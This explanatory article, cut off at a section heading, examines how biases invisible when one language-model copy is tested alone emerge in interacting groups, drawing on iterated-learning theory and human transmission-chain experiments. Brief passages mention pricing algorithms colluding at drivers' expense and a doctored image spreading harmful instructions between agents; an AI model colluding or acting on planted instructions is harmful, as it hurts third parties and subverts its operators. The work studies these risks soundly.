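# Why testing a single model can miss biases that appear when many copies interact

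## What does testing a single model measure, and what does it leave out?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, can favour one answer over another even when neither is better. Researchers usually test for these biases one copy of a model at a time. But many applications now run several copies that respond to one another, and a group of copies can develop a firm preference that appears only slightly or not at all when one copy is tested alone.

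Testing a single model can miss a bias that appears when copies of it interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct choose between two letters, Q and M, in a simple game. With no earlier rounds to consider, the model picked M 5,079 times and Q 4,921 times in 10,000 tries, about what a fair coin would produce. The researchers then put 24 copies into a group, paired them at random in each round, and gave both partners points whenever their letters matched. They ran the group 40 times from a fresh start, and it settled on M every time.

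Nothing in the rules favours M. Matching on either letter earns each player 100 points, a mismatch loses each player 50, and the prompt does not mention a group. If both letters were equally likely to win, 40 identical outcomes would occur about once in 550 billion attempts. An older version of the model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, chose Q slightly more often than M when tested alone (2,565 times to 2,435), but its groups also settled on M 40 times out of 40.

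The effect varies in strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split 5,016 to 4,984 between the two letters when tested alone, and its groups chose the favoured letter in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve, so the evidence for that model and pair of letters is weak. All of these models date from 2024, and measuring the effect in a newer model would require a new test.

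### The usual test

A single-agent test evaluates one copy of a model in isolation from other copies. The tester fixes a prompt, gives the model no history, and samples many answers. Flint Ashery and colleagues also shuffled the order of the letters in the prompt, because a model may favour an option just because it comes first. They left some randomness in the model's output, as most deployed systems do, so that repeated calls would give a range of answers.

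They then applied a binomial test, which calculates how often a fair coin would land at least as far from an even split as the observed count. For 5,079 out of 10,000, that is about 12% of the time, well above the customary 5% cut-off, so the test gives no reason to call the model biased. It doesn't show that the model is exactly neutral. The true share for M could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 49.8% to 51.8%, so any preference in the first choice has to be very small.

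The measurement is sound, then, but it covers only an agent's first round, before it has any history. From the second round on, each agent's prompt also contains a record of up to five recent rounds: what it chose, what its partner chose, and what they scored. The rules stay the same, but the added text can change the model's answer. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, describes an agent by a function *q*(*h*), the probability that it picks the first of two words given a history *h*. Each remembered round has four possible forms (two words for the agent, two for its partner), so a memory of up to five rounds allows 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different histories. The usual test estimates *q* only for the empty history, but the group's behavior after its first moves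 depends on *q* for the other 1,364.

Interaction also creates a feedback loop. One agent's choice of M enters its partner's memory and slightly shifts the partner's next choice, which then influences a third agent. If the model reacts slightly differently to evidence for M than to evidence for Q, that difference recurs across interactions. In naming games like this one, this asymmetry can push a group toward one option even when all its members start out neutral.

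Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, argue on these grounds that the isolated model is no longer the right unit for safety analysis. They want researchers to study the point where one agent's output becomes another's input, and the rules that govern the exchange: which outputs each agent can see, whether agents act in turn or at once, and how much they remember. The paper is a manifesto and relies mostly on other people's experiments, but its list is useful because a system's designer chooses every item on it, and a test on one copy with an empty history does not vary them.

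### Terms

In these experiments, a *bias* is a statistical preference among options that the task treats as equivalent. It may be harmless, such as a preference for the letter M, or harmful, such as a preference among job candidates of equal merit. An *individual bias* is the bias of a single agent, usually measured before it has interacted with others.

A *population* is the set of agents that interact. In most of the experiments, the agents are copies of one model that share the same trained parameters and differ only in the input they have received so far. *Transmission* happens when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's input. It can run along a line, with each agent reading only its predecessor's output, or back and forth within a group.

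A *collective bias* is a group's tendency, over many repeated runs, to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than the others. Repeated runs are necessary because the game rewards agreement, so any single group has to agree on something. One group's choice of M is evidence of a bias only if new groups keep choosing M too. Flint and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the extra imbalance that interaction adds to any imbalance the individuals already had.

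In the theory of learning, a *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data at hand. A Bayesian learner combines the prior with the data to reach a conclusion. A prior is easy to confuse with an individual bias, which is behaviour that researchers can observe directly, for example by counting how often a model gives each letter. The prior is part of an explanation of that behaviour, and researchers have to infer it from what a language model does, because nobody built the model as an explicit Bayesian reasoner.

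### Strengthening, creating and reversing a bias

Interaction can change a bias in at least three ways, and Flint and colleagues found examples of each. They simulated groups of 24 agents choosing between two words, with 1,000 runs per pair. They took the words from pairs that earlier research had marked as sensitive to social bias. To make the simulations practical, they extracted a model's choice probabilities once for every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They checked that the results closely matched those from groups whose agents called the model directly.

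| Relation | Word pair | One agent, no history | Groups of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens | American / Mexican | leans towards "Mexican" | settle on "Mexican" more often than the individual lean would suggest |
| Creates | White / African | neutral | favour "African" |
| Reverses | straight / gay | leans towards "straight" | favour "gay" |

The examples in the table hold for both Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. These preferences are not social attitudes, because the game uses the words as labels without context. Flint and colleagues caution that individual models might start with different preferences in a more natural task.

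When interaction only strengthens a bias, a single-agent test still identifies the favoured option but understates how often it will win. When interaction creates a bias, the test finds none even though the group is biased. Reversal is worse, because the test identifies the wrong option as the group's favourite. A developer who saw the model's lean towards "straight" and trained it to lean less might push its groups even further away from "straight".

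Testing a model alone may not predict which word a group will converge on. Four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his" when tested individually. In groups, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

Interaction does not always matter this much. Across the eleven word pairs that Flint and colleagues tested, GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective effects, whereas Llama groups almost always settled on the same word from each pair. Interaction might also weaken a bias. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists understanding when exchanges between agents amplify or dampen errors as an open problem.

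Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment", a phrase in their paper's title, to mean that a group's outcome departs from its members' initial preferences. In AI safety, misalignment normally means that a system's behaviour departs from human values or its developers' intentions, and they say that their sense does not directly correspond to this one. They take no position on which word a group ought to choose. A group would therefore count as misaligned if it dropped an ugly preference that its members started with, but not if it reproduced that preference.

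### Collusion, attack and summed error

Collusion is one of several problems with groups of AI agents that look similar to collective bias from outside. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as, generally, secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. It gives the example of the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. After adoption, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%, at the expense of drivers. Agents in the letter game also coordinate, but that is their task, and no third party is worse off because they picked M. Collusion raises the question of whether agents should be cooperating at all, while collective bias concerns which of several equally good agreements they reach.

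Attacks by outsiders are also a separate matter. Hammond and colleagues report work in which one doctored image, placed in a simulated network of up to a million agents, set off harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent through ordinary exchanges. In the 40 runs of the letter game, nobody planted any such content, and every agent began with the same instructions and an empty memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also treats deliberate attacks separately from unintended failures.

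Collective bias is most easily confused with the total effect of one error repeated across many copies. If a thousand copies of a slightly unfair model each screen job applications, a thousand sets of applicants face the same unfairness, even if the copies never interact. Hammond and colleagues describe a version in which different systems each treat the same people a little worse, and the small disadvantages compound. Such harms can be serious, but a single-agent test is well suited to finding them because the total can be calculated from the individual figure.

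The same arithmetic does not explain the results of the letter game. Suppose 24 copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each chose a letter once, without contact, and the majority decided, with a coin toss for ties. If the model's measured 50.8% lean to M is accurate, M would win about 53 of 100 such votes, but the groups that interacted chose M every time.

In a working system, agents built on the same model may share a blind spot and also pass the resulting errors to one another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives an example in which one agent's invented fact becomes a premise for the next. Measuring how much the exchange itself contributes requires comparing the interacting group with the same number of copies working alone.

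### How the question reached AI safety

Most AI safety research has studied one system at a time. Hammond and colleagues made this their central complaint in a February 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. They wrote that systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. They discuss bias only briefly, mainly under network effects. They point out that someone testing one model checks whether its text is biased, but in a network the main problem may be that information becomes slightly more biased each time it passes through a system.

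One experiment measured accuracy by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each of 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and answer ten factual questions about the original after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. Some of that loss surely comes from the styles requested, which included a humorous one and one for teenagers. The experiment is good evidence that small changes accumulate along a chain, but it provides little evidence about preferences among equivalent options.

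The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, includes a passage on multi-agent systems in its discussion of reliability problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a research tool in which a lead agent splits a question among several subagents. They warn that errors can spread between agents and that agents sharing a base model may fail together, but they add that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it omits bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. As a result, neither its passage on multi-agent systems nor any other section covers biases that appear only in groups of agents.

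Deployment has moved quickly since Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. Eighteen months later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reported that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. Those agents are beginning to deal with agents in other business units and other firms, and some interact with unknown agents on the open internet. The study draws on consultation with industry practitioners and does not count how many such systems exist, so it is better evidence that their use is growing than of how common they are.

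Official advice has followed. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *When AI agents interact* tells organisations to evaluate interacting agents together, as a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks those who deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even where each agent has passed its own safety evaluation. Officials mostly have in mind failures with a visible wrong answer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a public summary of the Australian study, mentions cascading errors, groups that reinforce a shared wrong belief, and collusion that nobody instructed. But a collective bias may involve no wrong answer. Each run of the letter game is a success on its own, because the 24 agents agree and collect their points. The preference for M shows up only when someone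 runs the group again.

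## How can passing information from learner to learner strengthen a weak bias?

In a simple chain, where each learner has one teacher, a slight preference can grow into a near-certain outcome if each learner commits to the explanation that looks most likely and the evidence is sometimes ambiguous. Learners then resolve every ambiguous case in favor of the preference, and the next learner sees only the result. If either condition fails, the chain may leave the bias at its original size or even eliminate it.

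The theory comes from research on language. Children learn to speak from the speech of people who learned in the same way, which linguists call iterated learning. From the late 1990s, researchers simulated such chains of learners on computers and found that orderly languages grew out of random ones. In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017), who built some of those simulations, describes a sceptical reply that perhaps the learning programs already had the order built in and the chains merely brought it out. This was hard to rule out because nobody could say exactly what biases a given neural network had. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, avoided the problem by using Bayesian learners, whose biases are stated explicitly as a prior.

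### One generation of the chain

Bayesian iterated learning repeats a short cycle:

1. A speaker holds a hypothesis, here a language *L*, and uses it to produce some data *d*.
2. A learner sees the data and works out how probable each language now is. Bayes' rule gives this posterior probability as P(*L* | *d*) = P(*d* | *L*) P(*L*) / P(*d*). Here P(*L*) is the prior, P(*d* | *L*) is the chance that a speaker of *L* would produce those data, and P(*d*) is the chance of the data averaged over all languages, weighted by the prior.
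3. The learner uses the posterior to choose one language.
4. The learner becomes the speaker and produces new data for someone else.

Learners see only the data their teacher produces, never the teacher's language itself. In the basic model, they all share one prior and know how often speakers make mistakes.

An example with two invented languages, A and B, shows how the chain behaves. Speakers of A normally produce the signal *a* and speakers of B the signal *b*, but each signal is wrong with probability 0.1. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.51 for A, which is almost no preference, and then hears two signals from one speaker.

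| Signals heard | Chance if the speaker uses A | Chance if the speaker uses B | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| two *a* | 0.81 | 0.01 | 98.8% |
| one of each | 0.18 | 0.18 | 51% |
| two *b* | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.3% |

The next learner's language depends on the current speaker's language and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. With two languages, two numbers describe it completely: the chance that a speaker of A has a pupil who ends up with B, and the chance that a speaker of B has a pupil who ends up with A. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, which gives

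share of A = P(B→A) / [P(A→B) + P(B→A)].

The share is an average over many chains, or over a long stretch of one chain. Any single chain keeps switching between the languages. Griffiths and Kalish point out that the long-run share depends on how faithfully learners pass on one language compared with the other.

### Learners who sample

The long-run result depends on how learners choose a language in step 3. Griffiths and Kalish began with learners who sample, picking each language with a probability equal to its posterior. A learner who is 51% confident in A picks A 51% of the time. For such learners, the long-run share of each language provably equals its prior probability.

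Suppose that the speakers in one generation already use each language in proportion to its prior probability. A given set of data *d* then turns up with probability P(*d*), the same quantity that Bayes' rule has in its denominator. The two cancel, so the share of the next generation that picks *L* is

Σ P(*L* | *d*) P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *L*) P(*L*) = P(*L*),

where the sums run over all possible data. The last step holds because the chances of all the data that a speaker of *L* might produce add up to 1. So once the shares equal the prior, they stay there. A Markov chain has only one such resting distribution, and approaches it from any starting point, provided that every language can eventually give way to every other and the chain does not cycle in a fixed rhythm.

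In the example, a sampling learner moves from A to B with probability 0.1076 and from B to A with probability 0.1120, so the formula gives A a share of 51%. More data or less noise would change how fast the chain reaches that share, but not the share itself. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the original language is a single piece of information whose influence fades, while the prior influences every new learner. Statisticians use the same alternation between hypotheses and data, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions they cannot easily calculate.

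A chain of samplers therefore reveals a bias without enlarging it. If all real learners behaved this way, and each had one teacher, a good enough measurement of one learner's prior would predict the long-run outcome. Psychologists have used this by running chains of people to uncover those people's shared expectations.

The result has exceptions even among samplers. If speakers never make mistakes and the two languages have nothing in common, no learner ever switches, and the first language lasts for ever. The proof also assumes that every generation gets the same amount of data. Chazelle and Wang (2016) dropped that assumption in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. They showed that, for a finite set of languages, the original can survive indefinitely with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if each learner gets slightly more data than the one before. The amount of data needs to grow only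 logarithmically with the generation number.

### Learners who maximise

A learner might instead always choose the most probable language, which gives it the best chance of matching the teacher. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found that this small change in the learner has large effects on the chain. They reported this in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a conference paper that shares its title with their better-known 2007 journal article.

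In the two-language example, a maximising learner picks A after two *a* signals and B after two *b* signals. After one of each, it always picks A, because A is then 51% likely and B 49%. A pupil of an A speaker therefore ends up with B only if both signals go wrong, which has probability 0.01. A pupil of a B speaker ends up with A if either signal goes wrong, which has probability 0.19. The long-run share of A is therefore 0.19 / 0.20, or 95%. Among chains that start with B, 64% have A after five generations and 85% after ten.

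The strength of the preference hardly matters. Any prior for A from just above 0.5 to just under 0.988 gives the same 95% share, because the learner makes the same three choices throughout that range. Above it, the learner chooses A even after two *b* signals, and A takes over permanently. Within the range, if each signal is wrong with probability ε, A's share is 1 − ε/2, so more reliable speakers produce a *more* lopsided result. At an error rate of 0.02, A's share rises to 99%.

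Transmission doesn't always amplify a bias, though. With only one signal per generation, the maximiser chooses whichever language the signal favours. It moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.1, so the long-run share of A is 50% and the bias disappears. A much stronger bias would disappear too, because a learner with a prior of 0.85 for A still chooses B after a single *b*. Three signals also give 50%, because one language always has a majority. The bias can affect the outcome only when the evidence leaves the learner undecided. Griffiths and Kalish produced such cases with a single signal by letting the two languages overlap. If the languages agree on half the objects a speaker might name, and speakers err 5% of the time, the favoured language has a long-run share of about 95%.

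So a test of one learner can overestimate or underestimate the effect a bias will have across many learners. Smith, Perfors and colleagues reached a similar view in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (2017), using experiments with artificial languages and a Bayesian model. They concluded that weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate, but that the relationship between learners' biases and the languages they produce "is not straightforward".

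Real learners may fall somewhere between sampling and maximising. In the 2007 article, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths modelled this range by letting learners choose each language with probability proportional to P(*L* | *d*) raised to a power *r*. Setting *r* to 1 gives sampling, and as *r* grows the learner comes closer to maximising. In the example with two signals and a prior of 0.51, *r* = 10 raises the long-run share of A only to 59%, and it takes *r* = 100 to reach 93%. With a prior of 0.6, *r* = 10 already gives 93%. The strength of a bias therefore stops affecting the outcome only when learners are close to pure maximisers. For learners between sampling and maximising, a very weak bias grows much less than a moderate one.

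Language models have a setting of the same mathematical form, called temperature, which raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results. A temperature below 1 corresponds to an *r* above 1. The parallel is loose, since temperature acts on words and *r* on whole hypotheses, but it suggests that testers should test a system at the temperature at which it will run.

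### Which test would have found the bias?

A tester who has one maximising learner from the example, and no chain, could miss its bias. Before any signals arrive, the learner gives A a probability of 51%, which looks harmless. It also seems even-handed when the evidence is clear, choosing A after two *a* signals and B after two *b* signals. But when it receives one of each, it picks A every time. A few dozen trials with this conflicting evidence would expose the bias that the other two tests miss, and 18% of learners receive such evidence whichever language their teacher uses.

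Asking for a choice before giving any evidence would also work, since a pure maximiser would always choose A. The letter game doesn't fit the simple theory in this respect, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's first choices were nearly even, whereas a maximiser with a slight preference for M would always have chosen M. The model's choices could still be lopsided once it had a history, and the natural histories to try are those in which the two letters have done equally well.

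The test with conflicting signals reveals much less about a sampling learner, which would pick A 51% of the time. Telling that apart from a fair coin takes roughly 10,000 trials. Missing the bias also matters less for a sampling learner, because a chain of samplers never strengthens it beyond 51%.

### The bottleneck

Learners rarely get enough data to be sure which answer is right, as the conflicting signals in the example illustrate. Researchers call this limit on the data passed from one learner to the next the bottleneck. The amount of data passed on affects only the speed of change for sampling learners, but it helps decide the outcome for maximisers.

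Dowman and colleagues showed this with a model of grammatical regularity. A language in their model expresses each of four meanings with one of four classes of form. It is completely regular if all the meanings take the same class, much as most English verbs form the past tense with *-ed*. That makes 256 possible languages, of which four are completely regular. The prior leans slightly towards regularity: any one of those four is about 1.7 times as probable as a language that puts every meaning in a different class. Learners hear a few examples, with a 5% error rate, and choose the most probable language. Adding up the probabilities that the paper gives for single languages produces these long-run totals:

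| | Completely regular | One exception | Less regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2% | 21% | 76% |
| 10 examples per learner | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| 6 examples | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| 3 examples | 84% | 16% | under 1% |

An irregular form survives only if the learner hears it. When a learner hears no form for a meaning, it uses the one its prior makes most probable, which is the regular form. A regular language can therefore be passed on intact even if the next learner hears only a small share of its examples. When learners hear fewer examples, the prior determines more of the language.

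The model also reproduces a pattern in real languages, where common words are more often irregular. The ten most common English verbs, for example, all have irregular past tenses. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones more often had irregular forms, because learners heard those forms often enough to keep them.

As in the two-language example, the strength of the prior made little difference. In the university lecture *Innateness and culture*, Kirby compares two priors. One makes a completely regular language 24 times as probable as a completely irregular one, and the other makes it only 16% more probable. Chains of maximisers produce the same outcome with either prior. But the prior has to contain some preference. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior probability, no type of language was favoured.

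A bottleneck can even introduce a bias that no learner started with. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) modelled learners who each make one new observation of the world and then pass on a compressed version of their beliefs. The true probabilities of three outcomes were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first learners started with no preference among them. When the channel could carry no information, every new learner received the same fairly confident belief that the three outcomes were equally likely. Later generations did worse than the first because they had to unlearn this belief. Accuracy after 20 generations rose steeply as channel capacity increased from about five to nine bits, and barely improved with more capacity.

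These learners keep receiving fresh evidence, while the learners in the language models don't, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But a summary that one agent writes for another is also a compressed message, and its format may favour some conclusions over others regardless of the agents' own preferences.

### More than one teacher

The reassuring result for samplers depends on each learner having a single teacher. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, relaxed that condition in a model with two languages, an unlimited population and an error rate of 0.05. The learners sample from their posteriors, as in Griffiths and Kalish's proof, but each signal may come from a different member of the previous generation. If the two languages start out equally common, the favoured one ends up with these shares:

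| Prior | 1 signal | 2 signals | 3 signals | 5 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 54.8% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 82.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

When each learner receives only one signal, it learns from a single teacher, and the outcome matches the learners' prior bias. With three signals, which can come from different teachers, a preference of 51 to 49 grows into near-unanimity, even though no learner always chooses the option it considers most probable.

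Smith traces this to learners' assumption that everything they hear comes from one language. If two signals out of three favour A, the speakers might be divided two to one, but the learner weighs the evidence as though a single speaker had made one mistake. At a 5% error rate, that makes A 19 times as likely as B before the prior is taken into account. Learners therefore follow the majority more often than its size warrants, and the majority grows with each generation. More data strengthens this effect, whereas it weakened the effect in the regularity model.

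The outcome also depends on the starting mix. With a prior of 0.6 and three signals, A wins only if it begins with more than about 45% of the population. Below that, B takes over even though every learner favors A.

Smith also tried a richer model with 27 languages, similar to the one for regularity. In that model, some languages with a high or middling prior ended up rarer than languages with the lowest prior, so a tester who ranked the languages by individual learners' preferences would have got even the order wrong.

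These results depend on learners who must settle on one language and don't realise that their teachers may use different ones. Smith suggests that if learners allowed for this, the population might return to the prior. Still, this set-up is closer to the letter game than a simple chain is, because an agent in that game usually learns from several partners.

### The world behind the data

Griffiths and Kalish also assumed that a language implies nothing about which things in the world are common. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, think this is often wrong, particularly for word meanings. A learner who has seen many small objects and many large ones, but few in between, has reason to expect words for "small" and "large" before hearing anyone speak.

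If *x* is the set of objects a learner sees and Q(*x*) is how often the world supplies them, sampling learners converge approximately to the average of P(*L* | *x*) over Q(*x*), rather than to the prior alone. The derivation requires each learner to see a representative selection of objects. If learners see no objects, they converge to the prior, as in the original result. In a small experiment, people's words for 36 squares came to divide them by size when the sizes fell into two clusters, and by shade when the shades did. Perfors and Navarro ran only two chains of 20 people in each condition, and they call the work preliminary.

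If they are right, the outcome depends on the material as well as on the learners. A test that uses bare letters or neutral labels is designed to remove any such structure, which makes the bias easier to interpret. But the same agents might settle on something different when they work with real documents in which some options appear far more often than others.

### Strong patterns from weak biases

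Linguists have often explained features that all languages share by supposing that people are born with firm constraints on what they can learn. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) tested that reasoning in a model that adds biological evolution to iterated learning. As Kirby describes it, each simulated learner inherits many genes, and each gene shifts the learner's prior slightly towards one of two types of language. Learners who speak like the rest of their generation have more offspring. One population started with no preference, and another started out able to learn only one type. Both finished in the same state, where almost everyone spoke the same type of language and their genes gave them the weakest possible bias towards it.

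If priors of 0.51 and 0.98 lead to the same language, as in the worked example, natural selection cannot favor one over the other, and random mutation gradually weakens the stronger one. When the researchers switched off cultural transmission, so that genes alone determined each learner's language, strong constraints did evolve.

The argument holds only if transmission amplifies the bias. In a chain of samplers with one teacher each, a feature would be near-universal only if the prior made it nearly certain, so the older inference would be sound. The evidence on whether people sample or maximise is mixed. Griffiths and Kalish cite many experiments in which people match their choices to the probabilities, as samplers do. Smith and Kirby, in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, argue that evolution would favour maximisers, who are more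 likely to share a language with those around them.

When amplification does occur, reducing the bias of individual learners may not reduce the bias of the group. In the two-signal example, a developer could train a maximising learner's preference for A down from 0.9 to 0.51, removing nearly all of the individual bias, and the chain would still settle at 95% for A. Lowering the preference slightly further, to 0.49, would make the chain settle at 95% for B.

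## Has this strengthening been seen in people?

Yes, but the size of the effect varies widely. Adults who learned an invented vocabulary on their own mostly reproduced the mixture of words they had heard, while chains of five such adults removed the mixture completely. When people could see several others' judgements, a small bias towards one colour roughly doubled. The word-learning chains are the closest human parallel to a bias that a single-agent test misses, although they reveal a preference for consistency rather than for any particular word.

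### Chains that forget where they started

Griffiths and Kalish, with a colleague, tested their theory on 288 psychology students in Louisiana. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar to go with it, learning the rule from feedback over 50 attempts. The student then made 50 more settings without feedback, and the next student was trained on these. The researchers ran 32 of these sequences, called transmission chains, with nine students in each. The first student in a chain learned a rising line (a wider horizontal bar went with a taller vertical one), a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random set of pairs.

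Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on the rising line. Three settled on the falling line and one never settled. The first lesson therefore had little influence on where a chain ended up, as the convergence theorem predicts. But earlier experiments had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn, so a test on single learners would have found this bias too.

### Words that become consistent

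Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, looked for a bias that single learners barely show. They taught 30 students at Berkeley invented names for six objects. Each object appeared ten times and had two possible names, with splits ranging from 10–0 to 5–5. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object. On average they stayed close to what they had heard, using a name 0.9 times if they had heard it once and 3.6 times if they had heard it three times. Only six of the 30 used a single name for every object.

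Fifty more students then formed ten chains of five, and each student's choices set the proportions for the next. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had just one name.

Chance can also remove variation from a chain, because a rare name sometimes drops out and cannot return, but this happens too slowly to explain the result. If each student had used a name as often, on average, as they had heard it, the probability that two namings of the same object differ would have fallen by a tenth per generation. About two-thirds of the variation would have remained after four generations, but none did.

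Chains do not make all material more consistent. In a control experiment, 50 people watched ten coin flips and predicted ten more, and each person's predictions became the next person's evidence. The first person in each chain saw a nine-to-one split, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching coins. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split, presumably because people expect coins to be fair. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, and the later members kept predicting lopsided results.

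It is less clear that the students' bias towards consistency was weak. In the model that best fits the data, learners sample from their posteriors, and their prior puts about 89% of its weight on one name being used more than 99% of the time. That is a strong expectation, but ten examples are enough to make it hard to detect. After hearing a name three times in ten, a learner with this prior estimates its frequency at 30.1%. A learner who began by treating all frequencies as equally likely would estimate 33.3%, and few experiments could detect the difference.

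Smith (2011), in *Learning Bias, Cultural Evolution of Language, and the Biological Evolution of the Language Faculty*, distinguishes these two possibilities, a weak prior that transmission exaggerates and a strong prior that plentiful data conceal. The distinction matters for testing because a tester can expose a strong prior without a chain, by giving the learner less evidence. I estimate from the fitted model that a student who had heard no examples and had to name a new object ten times would use the same name every time in about 93% of cases. The model isn't a perfect guide, though, because the students became consistent faster than it predicts. It would leave nearly half of the variation in place after four generations.

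Smith and Wonnacott (2010), in *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning*, found that a chain of learners can make a language consistent without losing either of two competing forms. They taught psychology students at Northumbria University a small language in which *glim cow* meant that one cow moves, and *glim cow fip* or *glim cow tay* meant that several do. One plural marker was three times as common as the other, and both occurred with every noun. Fifteen students learned the language alone, and 50 formed ten chains of five.

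Nine of the ten chains ended with a fully predictable language, and six of those nine still used both markers. Typically the marker had come to depend on the noun, with *fip* used for cows and pigs, say, and *tay* for rabbits and giraffes. Only three of the 15 students who learned alone produced a pattern more orderly than 95% of random arrangements of the same markers.

Smith and Wonnacott found the change by measuring how well the noun predicts the marker. Counting markers would have missed it even in the chains, because the average share of the originally more common marker did not shift reliably. Single learners also showed some bias by Smith and Wonnacott's measure. Three of the ten students who started the chains also produced significantly predictable languages, bringing the total to six of the 25 people who had learned from the original mixture. About one would be expected by chance.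 A large enough test of individuals could have detected the bias, but it would have given little indication that nearly every chain would end up fully predictable.

Earlier experiments on individual learners had found that children tend to make inconsistent language regular and that adults mostly don't. This misleadingly suggested that children are responsible for the regularity of real languages. In Smith and Wonnacott's experiment, an inconsistent language became regular after passing through a few generations of adult learners, without any children.

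Neither experiment reproduces the letter game exactly. Groups in that game repeatedly chose M, while the human chains differed in which marker they paired with which noun. Reali and Griffiths also reassigned the words at random for each student, so no word could build up an advantage.

### Seeing other people's judgements

*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which a preference for a particular option did grow. The researchers showed online workers 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which colour had more dots. Every correct answer earned a bonus. Some workers also earned a point for each dot of an assigned colour, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope that colour was in the majority but no reason to misreport what they saw.

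The first experiment had 2,400 participants. Some worked alone, and others first saw how eight earlier participants had judged the same picture. The researchers recoded those answers so that everyone in a network appeared to have the same assigned colour. Each network ran for eight waves of eight new participants. The assigned colour was the right answer exactly half the time, so an unbiased participant would choose it in about 50% of judgements. The table gives the actual shares, along with those from two later experiments that tested a remedy.

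| Experiment | Alone | In a network | In a network with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.2% | 61.8% | not tested |
| 2 | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

The networks also made people more accurate. In the first experiment, workers with an assigned colour were right 60.8% of the time when alone and 64.6% in networks. Other people's answers carry information about the picture as well as bias, and both accumulate.

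Hardy and colleagues describe a worker's choice with a formula:

log-odds of choosing a colour = α(*k* − *n*/2) + γ + β.

Here *k* of the *n* earlier workers chose that colour, α is the weight given to each of their answers, γ is the evidence in the picture and β is the worker's own bias. They estimated α at about 0.23 in the networks, and β at about 0.27 for people working alone. For a picture that favours neither colour, these values imply a long-run share of about 62%, close to what the networks produced. Each wave passes on slightly less than half of the shift it receives, so the bias soon levels off. If α were 0.6, the same individual bias would raise the share to about 90%. The group's bias therefore depends as much on how strongly people respond to one another as on how biased each person is.

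### Changing what people see

The remedy, called resampling, changes which answers the next wave sees. After each wave, the researchers estimated every worker's bias from all of that worker's judgements. They then weighted each judgement by the probability that an unbiased person would make it, divided by the probability that this worker would. They drew eight judgements at random according to these weights, allowing repeats, and showed them to the next worker.

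Suppose a picture gives no clue and each of eight viewers has a 60% chance of choosing green. A green answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and a blue answer gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If six viewers chose green and two chose blue, the green answers have two-thirds of the total weight, so the next person sees 5.3 green answers on average instead of six.

In the second experiment, with 2,464 participants, resampling removed about four-fifths of the bias that the network had added. The third, with 960 participants, passed on the judgements of the most biased workers more often, which made the problem harder, but resampling still removed nearly three-quarters of the added bias. Accuracy did not fall significantly in either experiment. Resampling did not reduce the bias that people brought with them, and Hardy and colleagues tested it in larger, more uneven networks only by simulation.

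The method needs a standard for what counts as unbiased, but nobody has to know the right answer. Hardy and colleagues assigned blue and green to equal numbers of people, so they could assume that the biases averaged out to zero and use that as their standard.

### When the learners differ

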